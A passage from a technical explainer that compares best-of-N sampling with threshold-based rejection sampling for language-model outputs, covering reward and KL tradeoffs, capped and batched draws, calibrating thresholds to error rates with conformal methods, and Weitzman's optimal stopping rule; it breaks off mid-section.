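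A rule of this kind that averages N draws therefore cannot exceed a mean percentile of 1 − 1/(2N). Stopping early can save at most a fraction 1/2 − 1/(2N) of best-of-N's draws while matching its quality. Jacobson and colleagues derive the same bound differently, by solving for the best stopping rule when each draw carries a fixed penalty.

### Equal KL divergence

At equal KL divergence, best-of-N gives the higher mean percentile. For N = 10, setting ln(1/p) equal to ln N − (N − 1)/N gives p = 0.246. At this divergence of 1.40 nats, the threshold has a mean percentile of 0.877, compared with 0.909 for best-of-10. For large N, the threshold's shortfall from a perfect mean percentile is about 1.36 times that of best-of-N. But the threshold needs fewer draws, about 4 on average instead of 10 when N = 10, so best-of-N in effect uses more computation to stay closer to the base model for a given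 mean percentile.

Gui and colleagues show that the highest win rate at a given KL divergence comes from multiplying each response's probability by exp(c · u), where u is the response's percentile and the constant c sets how far the distribution moves. This is the exponentially reweighted distribution from the previous section, with the percentile as the score. Its weights rise smoothly with the percentile. A sharp cutoff at the 90th percentile is inefficient because it gives the 90th and 99.9th percentiles the same weight and excludes the 89th.

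Best-of-N weights a response at reward percentile u in proportion to u^(N−1), which equals exp((N − 1) · ln u). When u is near 1, ln u is close to u − 1, so the weights are almost exponential in u. The approximation is poor for lower u, but when N is large, those responses have almost no probability under either best-of-N or exponential weighting. Best-of-10 reaches a mean percentile of 0.9091, and the highest possible at the same KL divergence is 0.9095. The gap is wider for best-of-2, which reaches 0.667 compared with a possible 0.676.

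Beirami and colleagues also plotted the threshold method, which they call "rewind-and-repeat". They compared it with best-of-N and the optimum in a model with three possible responses and in one where every response is improbable. In both, best-of-N was close to the optimum and better than the threshold method. But they conclude that the threshold method raises the reward more than best-of-N does for a given amount of computation.

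Best-of-N is nearly optimal for percentiles, but it may not be for mean scores. In the earlier example, summaries score 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Best-of-5 has a mean score of 1.87 and a KL divergence of 0.74 nats. The gradual acceptance rule, with β set to about 0.84, has the same KL divergence and a mean score of 1.95. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reports a similar gap. In its example, ordinary best-of-N stayed short of the best tradeoff between reward and KL divergence until N was about 50. The paper's alternative also draws N responses, but it picks one at random with weights that grow exponentially with the score. A separate parameter, λ, controls how strongly it favors the highest score. As N grows, the distribution of the selected response approaches the exponentially reweighted distribution at a rate of 1/N.

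Developers usually treat low KL divergence as a sign that selection has preserved the model's other abilities and habits, and how much the KL comparison matters depends on whether that is true. Gui and colleagues give some evidence that it is. On a dialogue task, best-of-8 achieved a high win rate with little change in average response length. They compared it with trained models, not with a threshold, so the experiment doesn't show whether a threshold would have changed length more.

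KL divergence from the base model is easier to estimate for a threshold than for best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues prove that if a run accepts its response on draw m, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m − 1), or 0 for m = 1, is an unbiased estimate of the threshold's divergence, ln(1/p). An operator can average these sums over many prompts without knowing p for any of them. For best-of-N, they propose an estimator that requires the base model's probability of the returned response. It tracked the true divergence closely in their tests, but they only conjecture that its average is never too low.

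### Stopping early with a cap

An operator can combine the two rules by capping threshold sampling at K draws and returning the best response if none meets the threshold. Welbl and colleagues did this with K = 4. The combined rule uses fewer draws than best-of-K whenever a response meets the threshold before the Kth draw.

Let q = (1 − p)^K be the chance that all K draws fail. The mean number of draws is (1 − q)/p. With probability 1 − q the program returns a passing response, whose mean percentile is 1 − p/2. With probability q it returns the best of K responses that all lie below percentile 1 − p, and their best has a mean percentile of (1 − p) · K/(K+1). Altogether,

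mean percentile = (1 − q) · (1 − p/2) + q · (1 − p) · K/(K+1).

For p = 0.1 and K = 10, q is 0.349. The program makes 6.5 draws on average, and the mean percentile is 0.651 · 0.95 + 0.349 · 0.818, or 0.904. This is only 0.005 below best-of-10 and uses 35% fewer draws.

The loss is small because the two rules often return the same response from the same ten draws. When all ten fail, both return the best of the ten. When at least one passes, the capped rule's mean percentile is 0.950 and best-of-10's is 0.958, so the draws that best-of-10 makes after the first success add only 0.008.

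| Cap K, with p = 0.1 | Mean draws | Mean percentile | Mean percentile of best-of-K | Runs that end below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 0.832 | 0.833 | 59% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.904 | 0.909 | 35% |
| 20 | 8.8 | 0.939 | 0.952 | 12% |
| 44 | 9.9 | 0.949 | 0.978 | 1% |

With a low cap K, the rule behaves almost like best-of-K. As the cap rises, the mean number of draws approaches 10 and the mean percentile approaches 0.95, the values for a threshold without a cap. Raising K from 10 to 20 adds only 2.3 draws on average, because most runs have stopped by the tenth draw.

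Limiting each prompt to ten draws lowers the mean percentile for the same average number of draws. At an average of 6.5 draws, the capped rule has a mean percentile of 0.904, compared with 0.923 for an uncapped threshold with p = 0.154.

The capped rule's KL divergence is close to that of best-of-N. With p = 0.1 and K = 10, it is 1.38 nats, against 1.40 for best-of-10, and no response becomes more than 6.5 times as likely. These figures suggest that a simple combination of the two rules recovers most of best-of-N's advantage on KL divergence with about two-thirds of the computation. Beirami and colleagues suggest that combining the rules might improve the balance between computation, reward and KL divergence, but leave this to future work.

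With a pass/fail test, the capped rule and best-of-K produce outputs with the same distribution, because each returns a passing response if any of the K draws passes and a failing one otherwise. When 1 in 10 programs passes, the capped rule with K = 10 takes 6.5 draws on average, while best-of-10 always takes 10.

### Parallel draws

Best-of-N fixes the number of responses in advance, so a server with enough capacity can generate all of them at once, and the user waits only for the slowest. In threshold sampling, the server has to score each response before it can determine whether to draw another. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that drawing N responses one at a time takes roughly N times as long as generating them in a single batch.

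Drawing in batches is a compromise that reduces waiting but generates some extra summaries. Suppose the program generates five summaries at a time and stops after the first batch that contains a passing one. With p = 0.1, a batch succeeds 41% of the time, so the program needs 2.4 batches and 12.2 summaries on average. Drawing one at a time needs only 10 summaries on average, but also 10 rounds of waiting. If the program returns the first passing summary in the batch, its output has the same distribution as in one-at-a-time drawing. The extra 2.2 summaries are the ones that come after the first passing summary in the final batch.

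### Rankings and cutoffs

Best-of-N needs only a ranking of responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for that prompt, or multiplying them by a positive constant, doesn't change which response it selects.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) would class a threshold as verification rather than ranking. A threshold needs scores whose absolute level is meaningful, which reward models trained on comparisons don't guarantee because, as Jacobson and colleagues point out, their raw scores aren't comparable across prompts. Suppose the scores for each prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and τ accepts the top tenth of responses to a typical prompt, so an acceptance takes 10 draws on average. If the reward model scores every response to another prompt 1 point higher, 39% pass and the average falls to 2.6 draws. If it scores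 them all 1 point lower, 1.1% pass and the average rises to about 89. The responses may be equally good in all three cases, and best-of-N would treat them identically.

Best-of-N only ranks candidates, so it always returns one, even if all ten programs it sampled fail their tests. Rejection sampling with a threshold and a cap on the number of samples can report failure instead, which lets the operator refuse, ask a person or try a stronger model.

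### Which constraint favors which rule

If the limit is on average computation, as when a developer generates answers overnight and nobody is waiting, a threshold gives the best quality within that limit. The cutoff must be reasonably accurate for each prompt, because prompts with a misplaced cutoff can use up the computation saved on the others. A threshold also suits an operator who worries about rare harmful responses that the score misses, because it gives the best quality for a given limit on the density ratio.

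Best-of-N is the better choice when waiting time is strictly limited and the server can run the draws in parallel. It is also better when the reward model ranks responses well but its scores have no stable level across prompts, or when the aim is to stay close to the base model on average, as measured by KL divergence, and extra draws take little compute.

If draws must run one after another and each prompt has a maximum number of draws, the capped rule is usually better than either pure rule. With a reliable pass/fail test, there is no reason to run best-of-N sequentially, because stopping at the first pass gives the same quality with fewer draws on average.

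## Setting the threshold by score, percentile or error rate

An operator can set the threshold as a fixed score, as a percentile of the base model's scores on each prompt, or as the score that keeps the rate of bad responses below a promised level. A threshold can also be based on how much computation another draw takes, but the first three methods don't require putting a value on computation.

### Fixed scores

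A fixed score works well as a threshold if a given score means the same thing for every prompt. This is true of a pass/fail test and of a calibrated classifier. For example, 90% of the responses that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.9 are acceptable. If the classifier is calibrated on the base model's responses to each prompt, then at least 95% of the responses accepted at a threshold of 0.95 are acceptable.

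*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to responses that make several claims. Each claim's score estimates the probability that it is true if the earlier claims are true, and the response's score is the product of its claims' scores. A biography with five claims at 0.98 each scores 0.904, and a sixth such claim lowers the score to 0.886, so a threshold of 0.9 would accept the shorter biography and reject the longer one. If each claim's score is calibrated given that the earlier claims are true, and later scores carry no extra information about earlier claims, then at most a fraction α of the responses accepted at a threshold of 1 − α contain a false claim. Emmenegger and colleagues add that real scores are much less well calibrated than this, so they set the threshold from labeled data.

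### Why preference scores have no common level

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model. In the form that Lambert uses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the probability that a labeler prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))).

If we add a number c(x), which may differ from prompt to prompt, to the score of every response to x, the numerator and both terms of the denominator are multiplied by exp(c(x)), which cancels. The preference probabilities therefore stay the same, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Training only adjusts the scores to make the observed comparisons probable, so a reward model that scored all cooking answers 3 points higher and all law answers 2 points lower would fit the comparisons equally well. But a threshold of 2.0 would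 then let through far more cooking answers.

The formula allows these offsets, and measurements show that score levels do differ between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with human ratings, to estimate how much of the variance in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. The between-prompt share was 0.34 to 0.64 for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It was 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.50 for Claude Haiku 5.5, two general-purpose models that rated the responses directly. For the human ratings it was −0.01, which is zero up to estimation error.

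With a share of 0.5, the prompts' mean scores have the same standard deviation as the scores within a prompt. If the means are normally distributed, about a third of prompts lie more than one standard deviation from the average. In the earlier example, a shift of that size changed the mean wait from 10 draws to 2.6 or 89, depending on its direction.

A reward threshold can keep very different shares of responses on different sets of prompts. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer dataset. These thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the responses in the other half, but on the newer HelpSteer2 dataset, five of the six kept 46% to 60%. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* compared 100 prompts, with 960 responses generated for each, and found that the median reward varied widely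 between prompts. It concluded that a fixed reward threshold is inadequate.

Training on ratings of single responses should help, because a model that predicts ratings is penalized when its scores for a prompt are all too high. It doesn't remove the problem, since three of the six reward models had been trained on such ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the effect of the level by training small models with and without a term that matches each prompt's mean score to its mean rating. They kept the top 30% of responses from the whole pool. For the larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the term raised the mean rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The version without the term ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs correct, compared with 75.3%), so using the usual test of a reward model would have meant choosing the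 version whose levels were less useful.

Another possible remedy is to collect comparisons between responses to different prompts, which would make reward levels comparable across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not restrict comparisons to a single prompt. If the mean quality of responses differs between prompts, cross-prompt pairs also differ more in quality on average, which should make them easier to label correctly. In practice, though, people may find it hard to say whether an answer about cooking is better than an answer about law.

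### A percentile for each prompt

A percentile threshold isn't affected by differences in score level between prompts, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change their order. For each prompt, the operator draws m pilot responses from the base model, scores them, and uses the k-th highest score as the threshold τ. With m = 100 and k = 10, the operator aims to accept about the top tenth of responses.

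The true acceptance probability p depends on the luck of the pilot. Because percentiles are uniform when scores are continuous, p is the k-th smallest of m independent uniform numbers. This follows a Beta(k, m − k + 1) distribution, with density proportional to

p^(k−1) · (1 − p)^(m−k)

and mean k/(m + 1). The mean number of further draws is the average of 1/p over this distribution. Dividing the density by p lowers the exponent of p by one, and integrating gives

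mean number of further draws = m/(k − 1).

For k = 1 the integral diverges, so the mean is infinite.

| Threshold, from m = 100 pilot draws | Mean of p | Middle 90% of p | Mean draws | Median draws | 95% of runs finish within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score (k = 1) | 0.010 | 0.0005 to 0.030 | infinite | 100 | 1,900 draws |
| Second highest (k = 2) | 0.020 | 0.004 to 0.047 | 100 | 42 | 346 draws |
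| Tenth highest (k = 10) | 0.099 | 0.055 to 0.152 | 11.1 | 7 | 34 draws |

For k = 1, the mean is infinite. After n further draws, each of the m + n responses is equally likely to be the highest, and all the new draws miss the threshold exactly when the highest is one of the m pilot responses. This has probability m/(m + n). The mean number of further draws is the sum of this probability over all n, which is infinite. With 100 pilot draws, 9% of runs take more than 1,000 further draws and 1% take more than 9,900. These are the runs in which the pilot happened to include an exceptionally good response.

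Setting the threshold at the highest pilot score (k = 1) also removes the guarantee on harms that the reward doesn't measure. As with a known threshold, selection can multiply a response's probability by at most the mean number of draws. This limit is 11.1 with k = 10, but there is no limit with k = 1.

The pilot takes 100 draws, which is hard to justify for a single response. With the same draws, best-of-100 would return a response with a mean percentile of 0.990, while sampling with k = 10 needs 11 more draws on average and reaches 0.950. An operator who needs only one response but wants to limit the density ratio can pick one of the ten highest-scoring pilot responses at random. This needs no more draws, makes no response more than 10 times as likely as ordinary sampling does, and has a mean percentile of 0.946. A separate pilot is worthwhile mainly when the same prompt will be used many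 times, for example to generate training data.

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N* describes an algorithm that targets the 99th percentile of each prompt's rewards and estimates it from fewer draws. After each draw, the algorithm exponentiates the rewards so far, fits an exponential curve to those above the median, and reads the 99th percentile off the curve. This lets it estimate a score it may not have drawn yet, but the estimate will be wrong if the upper tail doesn't follow the fitted curve.

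One version of the algorithm lets the operator choose how far short of this benchmark a response may fall. If the benchmark score is κ, a response with score v has an acceptance rate of

2 · exp(v) / (exp(v) + exp(κ)),

or 1 if v is at least κ. This is twice the Bradley-Terry probability that a labeler prefers the response to one at the benchmark. With a target rate of 0.9, the program can stop at a score 0.2 below its estimate of the 99th percentile, and with a target of 0.75 at a score 0.5 below it. These margins have the same meaning for every prompt because they are score differences within a prompt. In tests with four language models and two reward models, the rates that the algorithm achieved followed the targets closely.

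### What a percentile leaves out

A percentile threshold guarantees only that an accepted response scores well compared with the base model's other responses to the same prompt. Suppose the base model solves a mathematics problem once in 1,000 attempts. A threshold that accepts the top tenth can raise the share of correct answers to at most 1 in 100, even if the score ranks every correct answer first. On a problem where 99% of answers are correct, the same threshold discards nine answers out of ten, nearly all of them correct.

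Subtracting a prompt's mean score from the scores of its responses can also discard useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took four responses to each of 378 HelpSteer prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores, first using the raw scores and then after subtracting the mean score of twelve separate responses to the same prompt. The subtraction lowered the mean human rating of the selected responses for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The responses selected only after the subtraction had mean ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for those they replaced.

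The raw levels helped because the human ratings in HelpSteer also differ between prompts, with a between-prompt share of 0.26, and the reward models' levels partly follow these differences. In this experiment, the selection could skip prompts with poor responses. Threshold sampling has to return something for every prompt, so a raw level would mainly help it recognize prompts it shouldn't answer. The levels aren't useful for this on HelpSteer2, where ratings don't differ between prompts.

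### Calibrating to a promised error rate

If an operator wants to promise that at most 5% of returned responses are bad, neither a score nor a percentile is enough without labels. The operator can calibrate the threshold as follows:

1. Collect calibration prompts that resemble those the system will receive.
2. For each candidate threshold, run threshold sampling on these prompts and label each returned response as good or bad.
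3. Compute an upper limit on the true error rate at each threshold.
4. Keep the thresholds whose upper limit is below the target, and use the one that needs the fewest draws.

Suppose threshold sampling returns a response for each of 300 prompts and 6 of the responses are bad. The observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could be higher. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which 6 or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time. If the prompts are independent, the number of errors has a binomial distribution, and the limit is 3.9%. The threshold therefore qualifies for a target error rate of 4%, but not 3%.

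Strict error-rate targets require many labels. Even with no errors, it takes 59 labeled accepted responses to bring the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

The operator needs fewer labels than step 2 suggests. Threshold sampling returns the first response to reach τ, so the operator can store one sequence of 50 draws for each prompt and reuse it for every candidate threshold. A response can be returned only if it scores higher than every draw before it. The j-th draw does so with probability 1/j, so a sequence of 50 contains 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50, or about 4.5, such responses on average. Labeling only these takes about 1,350 labels for 300 prompts, regardless of the number of candidate thresholds. The resulting error rates apply to a sampler with a cap of 50 draws.

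### Correcting for several thresholds

The 95% limit applies to a single threshold that the operator chose in advance. If the operator instead tests ten thresholds whose true error rates are all just above 5%, each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 50%. It would be about 40% if the tests were independent, and is probably lower because the tests share the same prompts.

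The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level among the tests, so each of ten thresholds must pass at the 0.5% level. The upper limit on the error rate for 6 errors among 300 then rises from 3.9% to 5.1%, and the threshold no longer qualifies for a target error rate of 5%.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this loss. The operator orders the thresholds in advance, for example from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. A bad threshold can qualify only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The disadvantage is that an early failure can end the search before it reaches thresholds that could have passed. A very strict threshold might accept a response for only 40 of the prompts before the cap. Even with no errors among those 40, the upper limit on its error rate would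 be 7.2%, and the procedure would stop there.

### Conformal Language Modeling

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that use labeled examples to guarantee an error rate without assuming that the underlying model is accurate. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to repeated sampling. Its method returns a set of responses rather than one, and calibrates three thresholds together. It rejects a response that is too similar to one already in the set, or whose length-adjusted probability under the language model is too low. It stops sampling when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples.

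One of their confidence measures is the quality of the best response in the set. With this measure, the stopping rule is the same as in threshold sampling, but the guarantee is only that the set contains at least one acceptable response. The chance of this is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the operator's error target, and the guarantee holds for at least 95% of possible calibration sets.

To test a combination of thresholds, Quach and colleagues count the calibration prompts for which the set contains no acceptable response. They then compute the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were ε. For 6 failures among 300 prompts and ε = 5%, this probability is 0.7%, so the combination passes at the 5% level. Ten candidate values for each of the three thresholds would give 1,000 combinations, and a Bonferroni correction would require a probability below 0.005%. Quach and colleagues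 instead use part of the calibration data to find promising combinations, then use the rest to test those combinations with fixed-sequence testing. If no combination passes, the method abstains.

They tested the method on three tasks:

- Chest X-ray reports from the MIMIC-CXR dataset, where an acceptable report had to match a radiologist's on 14 automatically extracted labels.
- Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, where an acceptable summary had to overlap enough with one written by a person.
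- Trivia questions from TriviaQA, where the answer had to match exactly.

Over 100 trials, the average failure rate was often close to the target and never above it. On the trivia questions, using the model's own probabilities produced sets that were, on average, less than half the size of those from a method that returned the first k samples. On the two tasks with longer texts, the first-k method's sets were about as small, but it wasted more samples.

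### When the threshold changes the draws

A filter on finished responses is easier to calibrate than a threshold sampler, because making the filter stricter removes some responses without changing the rest. A threshold sampler replaces each response it rejects with a new draw, so each threshold produces a different distribution of returned responses.

The error rate among above-threshold draws in a labeled pool from the base model can be far from the error rate of threshold sampling. Suppose there are 100 easy and 100 hard prompts, with 100 draws for each. On easy prompts, half of the draws pass and 1% of those are wrong. On hard prompts, 1% pass and 30% of those are wrong. The pool contains 5,100 passing draws, 80 of which are wrong, for an error rate of 1.6%. But threshold sampling returns one response per prompt, so half of its responses are to hard prompts and its error rate is 15.5%.

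To correct for this, the operator can weight each passing draw by 1/p, where p is the probability that a draw for that prompt passes, so that every prompt counts equally. The operator has to estimate p, which is difficult on a hard prompt because none of the draws may pass. The error rate also may not fall as the threshold rises, because a slightly stricter threshold may remove a correct response and keep a wrong one. Standard conformal methods can correct for a known change in distribution, but here the change depends on the threshold, which depends on the calibration data.

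Emmenegger and colleagues solve these problems with a method that labels only base-model draws. They add an abstention, such as "I don't know", to the base model's possible responses, with a small probability β that they usually set to 0.1. An abstention always passes the threshold and counts as correct. For each calibration prompt, they draw M = 20 responses. If a of these pass the threshold and w of the passing ones are wrong, they estimate the error rate for the prompt as

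H = (1 − β) · (w/M) / (β + (1 − β) · (a/M)).

With 4 passing responses, 1 of them wrong, H is 0.045/0.28, or 0.16. If a stricter threshold removes one of the correct responses, H rises to 0.19. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore replace H at each threshold with its highest value at that threshold or any stricter one, so that the replacement never increases as the threshold rises. They sum these values over the n calibration prompts, add 1 as if the new prompt were certain to produce an error, and divide by n + 1. The calibrated threshold is the lowest one at which the result is at most the target α.

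This guarantee is weaker than a 95% upper limit because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets. For a single fixed threshold with 6 errors among 300 prompts, the same calculation gives 7/301, or 2.3%, compared with an upper limit of 3.9%.

### Biographies, mathematics and a limited budget

Emmenegger and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 682 people and other entities from the FActScore dataset, and on 500 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The base model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o scored each claim, and GPT-5.4 provided the labels. GPT-4o gave only a few distinct scores, so the researchers added a little random noise to break ties. In each of ten random splits, they tested on 50 prompts and calibrated on the rest.

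The average error rate stayed within the target at every level on both datasets. An earlier method by Mohri and Hashimoto, used for comparison, deletes doubtful claims from a finished response. On mathematics problems with a target of 60% correct or higher, it very often left an incomplete solution. Among the answers the sampling method gave, the share of complete solutions rose as the target became stricter.

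The results for biographies were more mixed. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, rated the sampled biographies higher than the edited ones when the method gave an answer. When abstentions counted too, the edited biographies did better. The sampled biographies were also slightly less likely to be entirely correct.

Abstentions help the method keep its promised error rate. In the example with 4 passing responses, the method abstains 36% of the time. Its error rate is 16% if abstentions count as correct, but 25% among the answers it gives. If only one of the 20 responses passes, it abstains 69% of the time. An operator who cares about the error rate among the answers users see should therefore measure it separately.

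The guarantee is exact for a program that draws 20 responses and chooses among the abstention and the responses that pass, but for threshold sampling it holds only in the limit of many calibration draws per prompt. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore ran threshold sampling on the biographies with a cap of 50 attempts. They compared two fallbacks, one that abstained and a pessimistic one that returned a false claim with a perfect score. With β at 0.1 or 0.2, the error rate stayed within the target even with the false claim. As β approached 0, the error rate exceeded strict targets with the false claim but still met them with abstention.

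A larger β makes a run less likely to use up all 50 attempts. If each attempt has probability β of being an abstention, at most 0.9^50, or 0.5%, of runs use all 50 at β = 0.1, compared with up to 61% at β = 0.01. The promised error rate still held under the cap because the program abstained, either early or at the end.

Without abstention, some targets may be impossible to meet at any threshold. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) applied conformal calibration to a related method that samples several answers to a question and ranks them by frequency. Coverage, the share of questions for which the returned set included a correct answer, fell short of the target only when the model couldn't solve some of the questions at all. On the questions it could solve, coverage was at least 93% in every test.

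### When new prompts differ from the calibration prompts

These guarantees assume that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. Quach and colleagues require all the prompts to be independent draws from the same distribution. Emmenegger and colleagues require only exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the calibration prompts and the new prompt is equally likely. Both assumptions fail if the new prompts are harder, cover other topics or come from users looking for the system's weaknesses. Both groups tested their methods on held-out prompts from the same datasets, so their results support the calculations but provide little evidence about how well a threshold transfers to other kinds of prompts.

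A change in the mix of prompts alone can invalidate the guarantee on the error rate. Suppose the error rate among returned responses is 1% on easy prompts and 30% on hard ones. If 5% of the calibration prompts are hard, the overall error rate is about 2.5%. If 20% of the new prompts are hard, it rises to 6.8% with the same model and threshold. Even without such a change, a user who asks only hard questions would face an error rate of 30%, well above the average.

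Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a threshold to limit the share of poor responses and examined how well it transferred. That share stayed within five percentage points of its original value for four of the six reward models. With a target of 5%, a five-point error could double the share of poor responses. An operator can guard against this by labeling a sample of returned responses while the system is in use and recalibrating when the error rate rises. The operator also needs to recalibrate after any change to the base model, its sampling temperature or the score, because each affects which responses pass.

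## Setting the threshold by the cost of another sample

If an operator can express the computing cost of one more sample in the same units as the score, each prompt has a best threshold, so the operator doesn't have to choose a percentile or an error rate.

Economists know this problem as Pandora's box problem, which Martin Weitzman solved in a 1979 paper. A searcher faces a set of closed boxes, each of which contains a reward from a known distribution and has a known cost to open. The searcher opens boxes one at a time, can stop at any point, and keeps the best reward found, aiming to maximize that reward minus the total cost of opening boxes. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* treats each response from a language model as a box, with the score as the reward and the computation as the cost. All responses to a prompt are drawn from the same distribution, so the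 boxes are identical until opened and the only decision is when to stop.

### The fair cap

Let R be the score of a new draw and c its cost. If the best score so far is z, the draw improves on it by R − z if R is higher and by nothing otherwise, so the expected improvement is E[max(R − z, 0)]. This shrinks as z rises. The fair cap is the score τ at which the expected improvement equals the cost:

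E[max(R − τ, 0)] = c.

Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the cap K, which limits the number of draws.

In the earlier example, summaries score 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Suppose each draw costs 0.1. If the best score so far is 1, another draw has a 15% chance of gaining 1 point and a 5% chance of gaining 2. The expected improvement is 0.25, so the draw is worth its cost. If the best score is 2, the expected improvement is only 0.05, so the program should stop. The fair cap is 1.75 at this cost. If a draw costs 0.02, the fair cap rises to 2.6, and the program should keep drawing until a summary scores 3.

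Weitzman's rule for identical boxes is to stop at the first score that reaches the fair cap. To prove that no rule does better, suppose a rule makes T draws. The best of the T scores can't exceed τ plus the total amount by which the scores exceed τ:

max(R₁, …, R_T) ≤ τ + Σ max(Rᵢ − τ, 0).

Each term in the sum averages c, by the definition of the fair cap. By Wald's identity, the whole sum averages c · E[T], which is the expected cost of the draws. Subtracting that cost leaves at most τ, so no rule has an expected net value above the fair cap. Weitzman's rule achieves this value because only its last draw adds anything to the sum, which makes the two sides equal. In the example with a cost of 0.1, the accepted summaries have a mean score of 2.25 and take 5 draws on average, for a net value of 2.25 − 0.5 = 1.75.

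The threshold stays the same however many draws have failed, because the money already spent doesn't affect what the next draw can gain. It also stays the same if the number of draws is limited, provided the best response so far is used when they run out. This is because one more draw is worth its cost whenever the best reward so far is below the fair cap, even if it is the last draw allowed, and no further draw is worth its cost once the best reward is above the fair cap.

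With a pass/fail test, the fair cap determines only whether to sample at all. Suppose a passing program is worth 1 and a failing one 0, and each sample costs c and passes with probability p. If c is no more than p, the fair cap is 1 − c/p. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.02, it is 0.8, so sampling until a program passes is worthwhile. For p = 0.01 and the same c, a sample costs 0.02 but is worth only 0.01 on average, so the fair cap is −0.01 and the operator is better off not sampling.

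### Percentile rewards

The equation is easy to solve when the reward is the response's percentile. R is then uniform between 0 and 1, and the expected improvement over τ is the integral of u − τ from τ to 1, which is (1 − τ)²/2. Setting this equal to c gives

τ = 1 − √(2c).

For example, if c = 0.005, a draw is worthwhile only if it raises the expected percentile by at least 0.005. The fair cap is then 0.9, and the program makes 10 draws on average. Accepted responses have a mean percentile of 0.95, and subtracting 0.05 for the draws leaves a net value of 0.90. Best-of-N has a net value of N/(N+1) − 0.005 · N, which peaks at about 0.864 when N = 13.

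| Cost of a draw | Fair cap and net value | Mean draws | Best fixed N | Net value of best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 6 | 0.737 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 13 | 0.864 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 70 | 0.972 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 140 | 0.986 |

The mean number of draws is 1/√(2c), so it doubles only when the cost of a draw falls to a quarter.

Few operators know the cost of a sample precisely, but moderate errors do little harm. A threshold that accepts a fraction p of responses has a net value of 1 − p/2 − c/p, where c is the cost of one sample. With c = 0.005, an operator who overestimates the cost by a factor of four sets the threshold at the 80th percentile, and one who underestimates it by a factor of four sets it at the 95th. Both get a net value of 0.875, more than best-of-N sampling achieves with any fixed N. The threshold keeps this advantage anywhere between about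 the 77th and 96th percentiles.

If the cost of a draw is measured in percentiles, every prompt gets the same mean number of draws, even one whose responses are all about equally good. Measuring the cost in raw score points leads to more draws on prompts whose scores vary more. Suppose scores are normally distributed and a draw costs 0.1 points. With a standard deviation of 1, the optimal threshold is 0.90 points above the mean, and the program makes about 5.5 draws on average. With a standard deviation of 2, the threshold is 2.51 points above the mean, and the average rises to about 9.6 draws. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt moves the threshold by the same amount and changes nothing else, so this method works even when score levels differ between prompts. It still requires that one point be worth the same on every prompt.

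An operator with a fixed budget and no natural value for c can adjust c until the average number of draws fits the budget. If points are comparable across prompts, using the same c for every prompt gives the highest total score for that budget, because with different values the operator could raise the total by moving draws from prompts where another draw adds little to prompts where it adds more.

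### When the distribution is unknown

In practice, nobody knows the score distribution for a new prompt, so the program has to estimate the fair cap from the same draws it is choosing among. Each draw therefore adds a candidate and improves the estimate. Because the threshold can rise or fall with the estimate, a response that was below it earlier may exceed it later. The program therefore has to keep its best response so far, which may not be the last one it drew.

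Estimating the value of another draw requires some assumption about the shape of the reward distribution. Twenty responses that all score about 1 can't rule out a 1-in-1,000 chance of a response that scores 1,000. If that chance existed, another draw would add about 1 point on average. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N* notes that no stopping rule can limit losses for every possible distribution, so it assumes a known family of distributions with unknown parameters.

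Its general rule, UCB Pandora's Box, uses the upper confidence bound from research on bandit problems, in which a program learns which of several options gives the highest average reward by trying them. After each draw, the program calculates a value that the true fair cap is unlikely to exceed, and stops when the best score so far reaches it. This errs toward drawing more, because each extra draw uses a little more compute but supplies evidence that can correct the error, while a program that stops too early gets no more evidence.

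If scores follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, the fair cap is μ · ln(μ/c), so a high estimate of μ gives a high estimate of the fair cap. For this case, the paper proves that when the confidence bounds hold, the expected loss compared with Weitzman's rule is at most about μ, apart from logarithmic factors. The bounds are loose. With a 5% allowed chance of error, they inflate the estimated mean by half until the program has made about 370 draws.

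### Estimating the fair cap while sampling

The version for language models makes different assumptions, so this theorem doesn't cover it directly. It works as follows:

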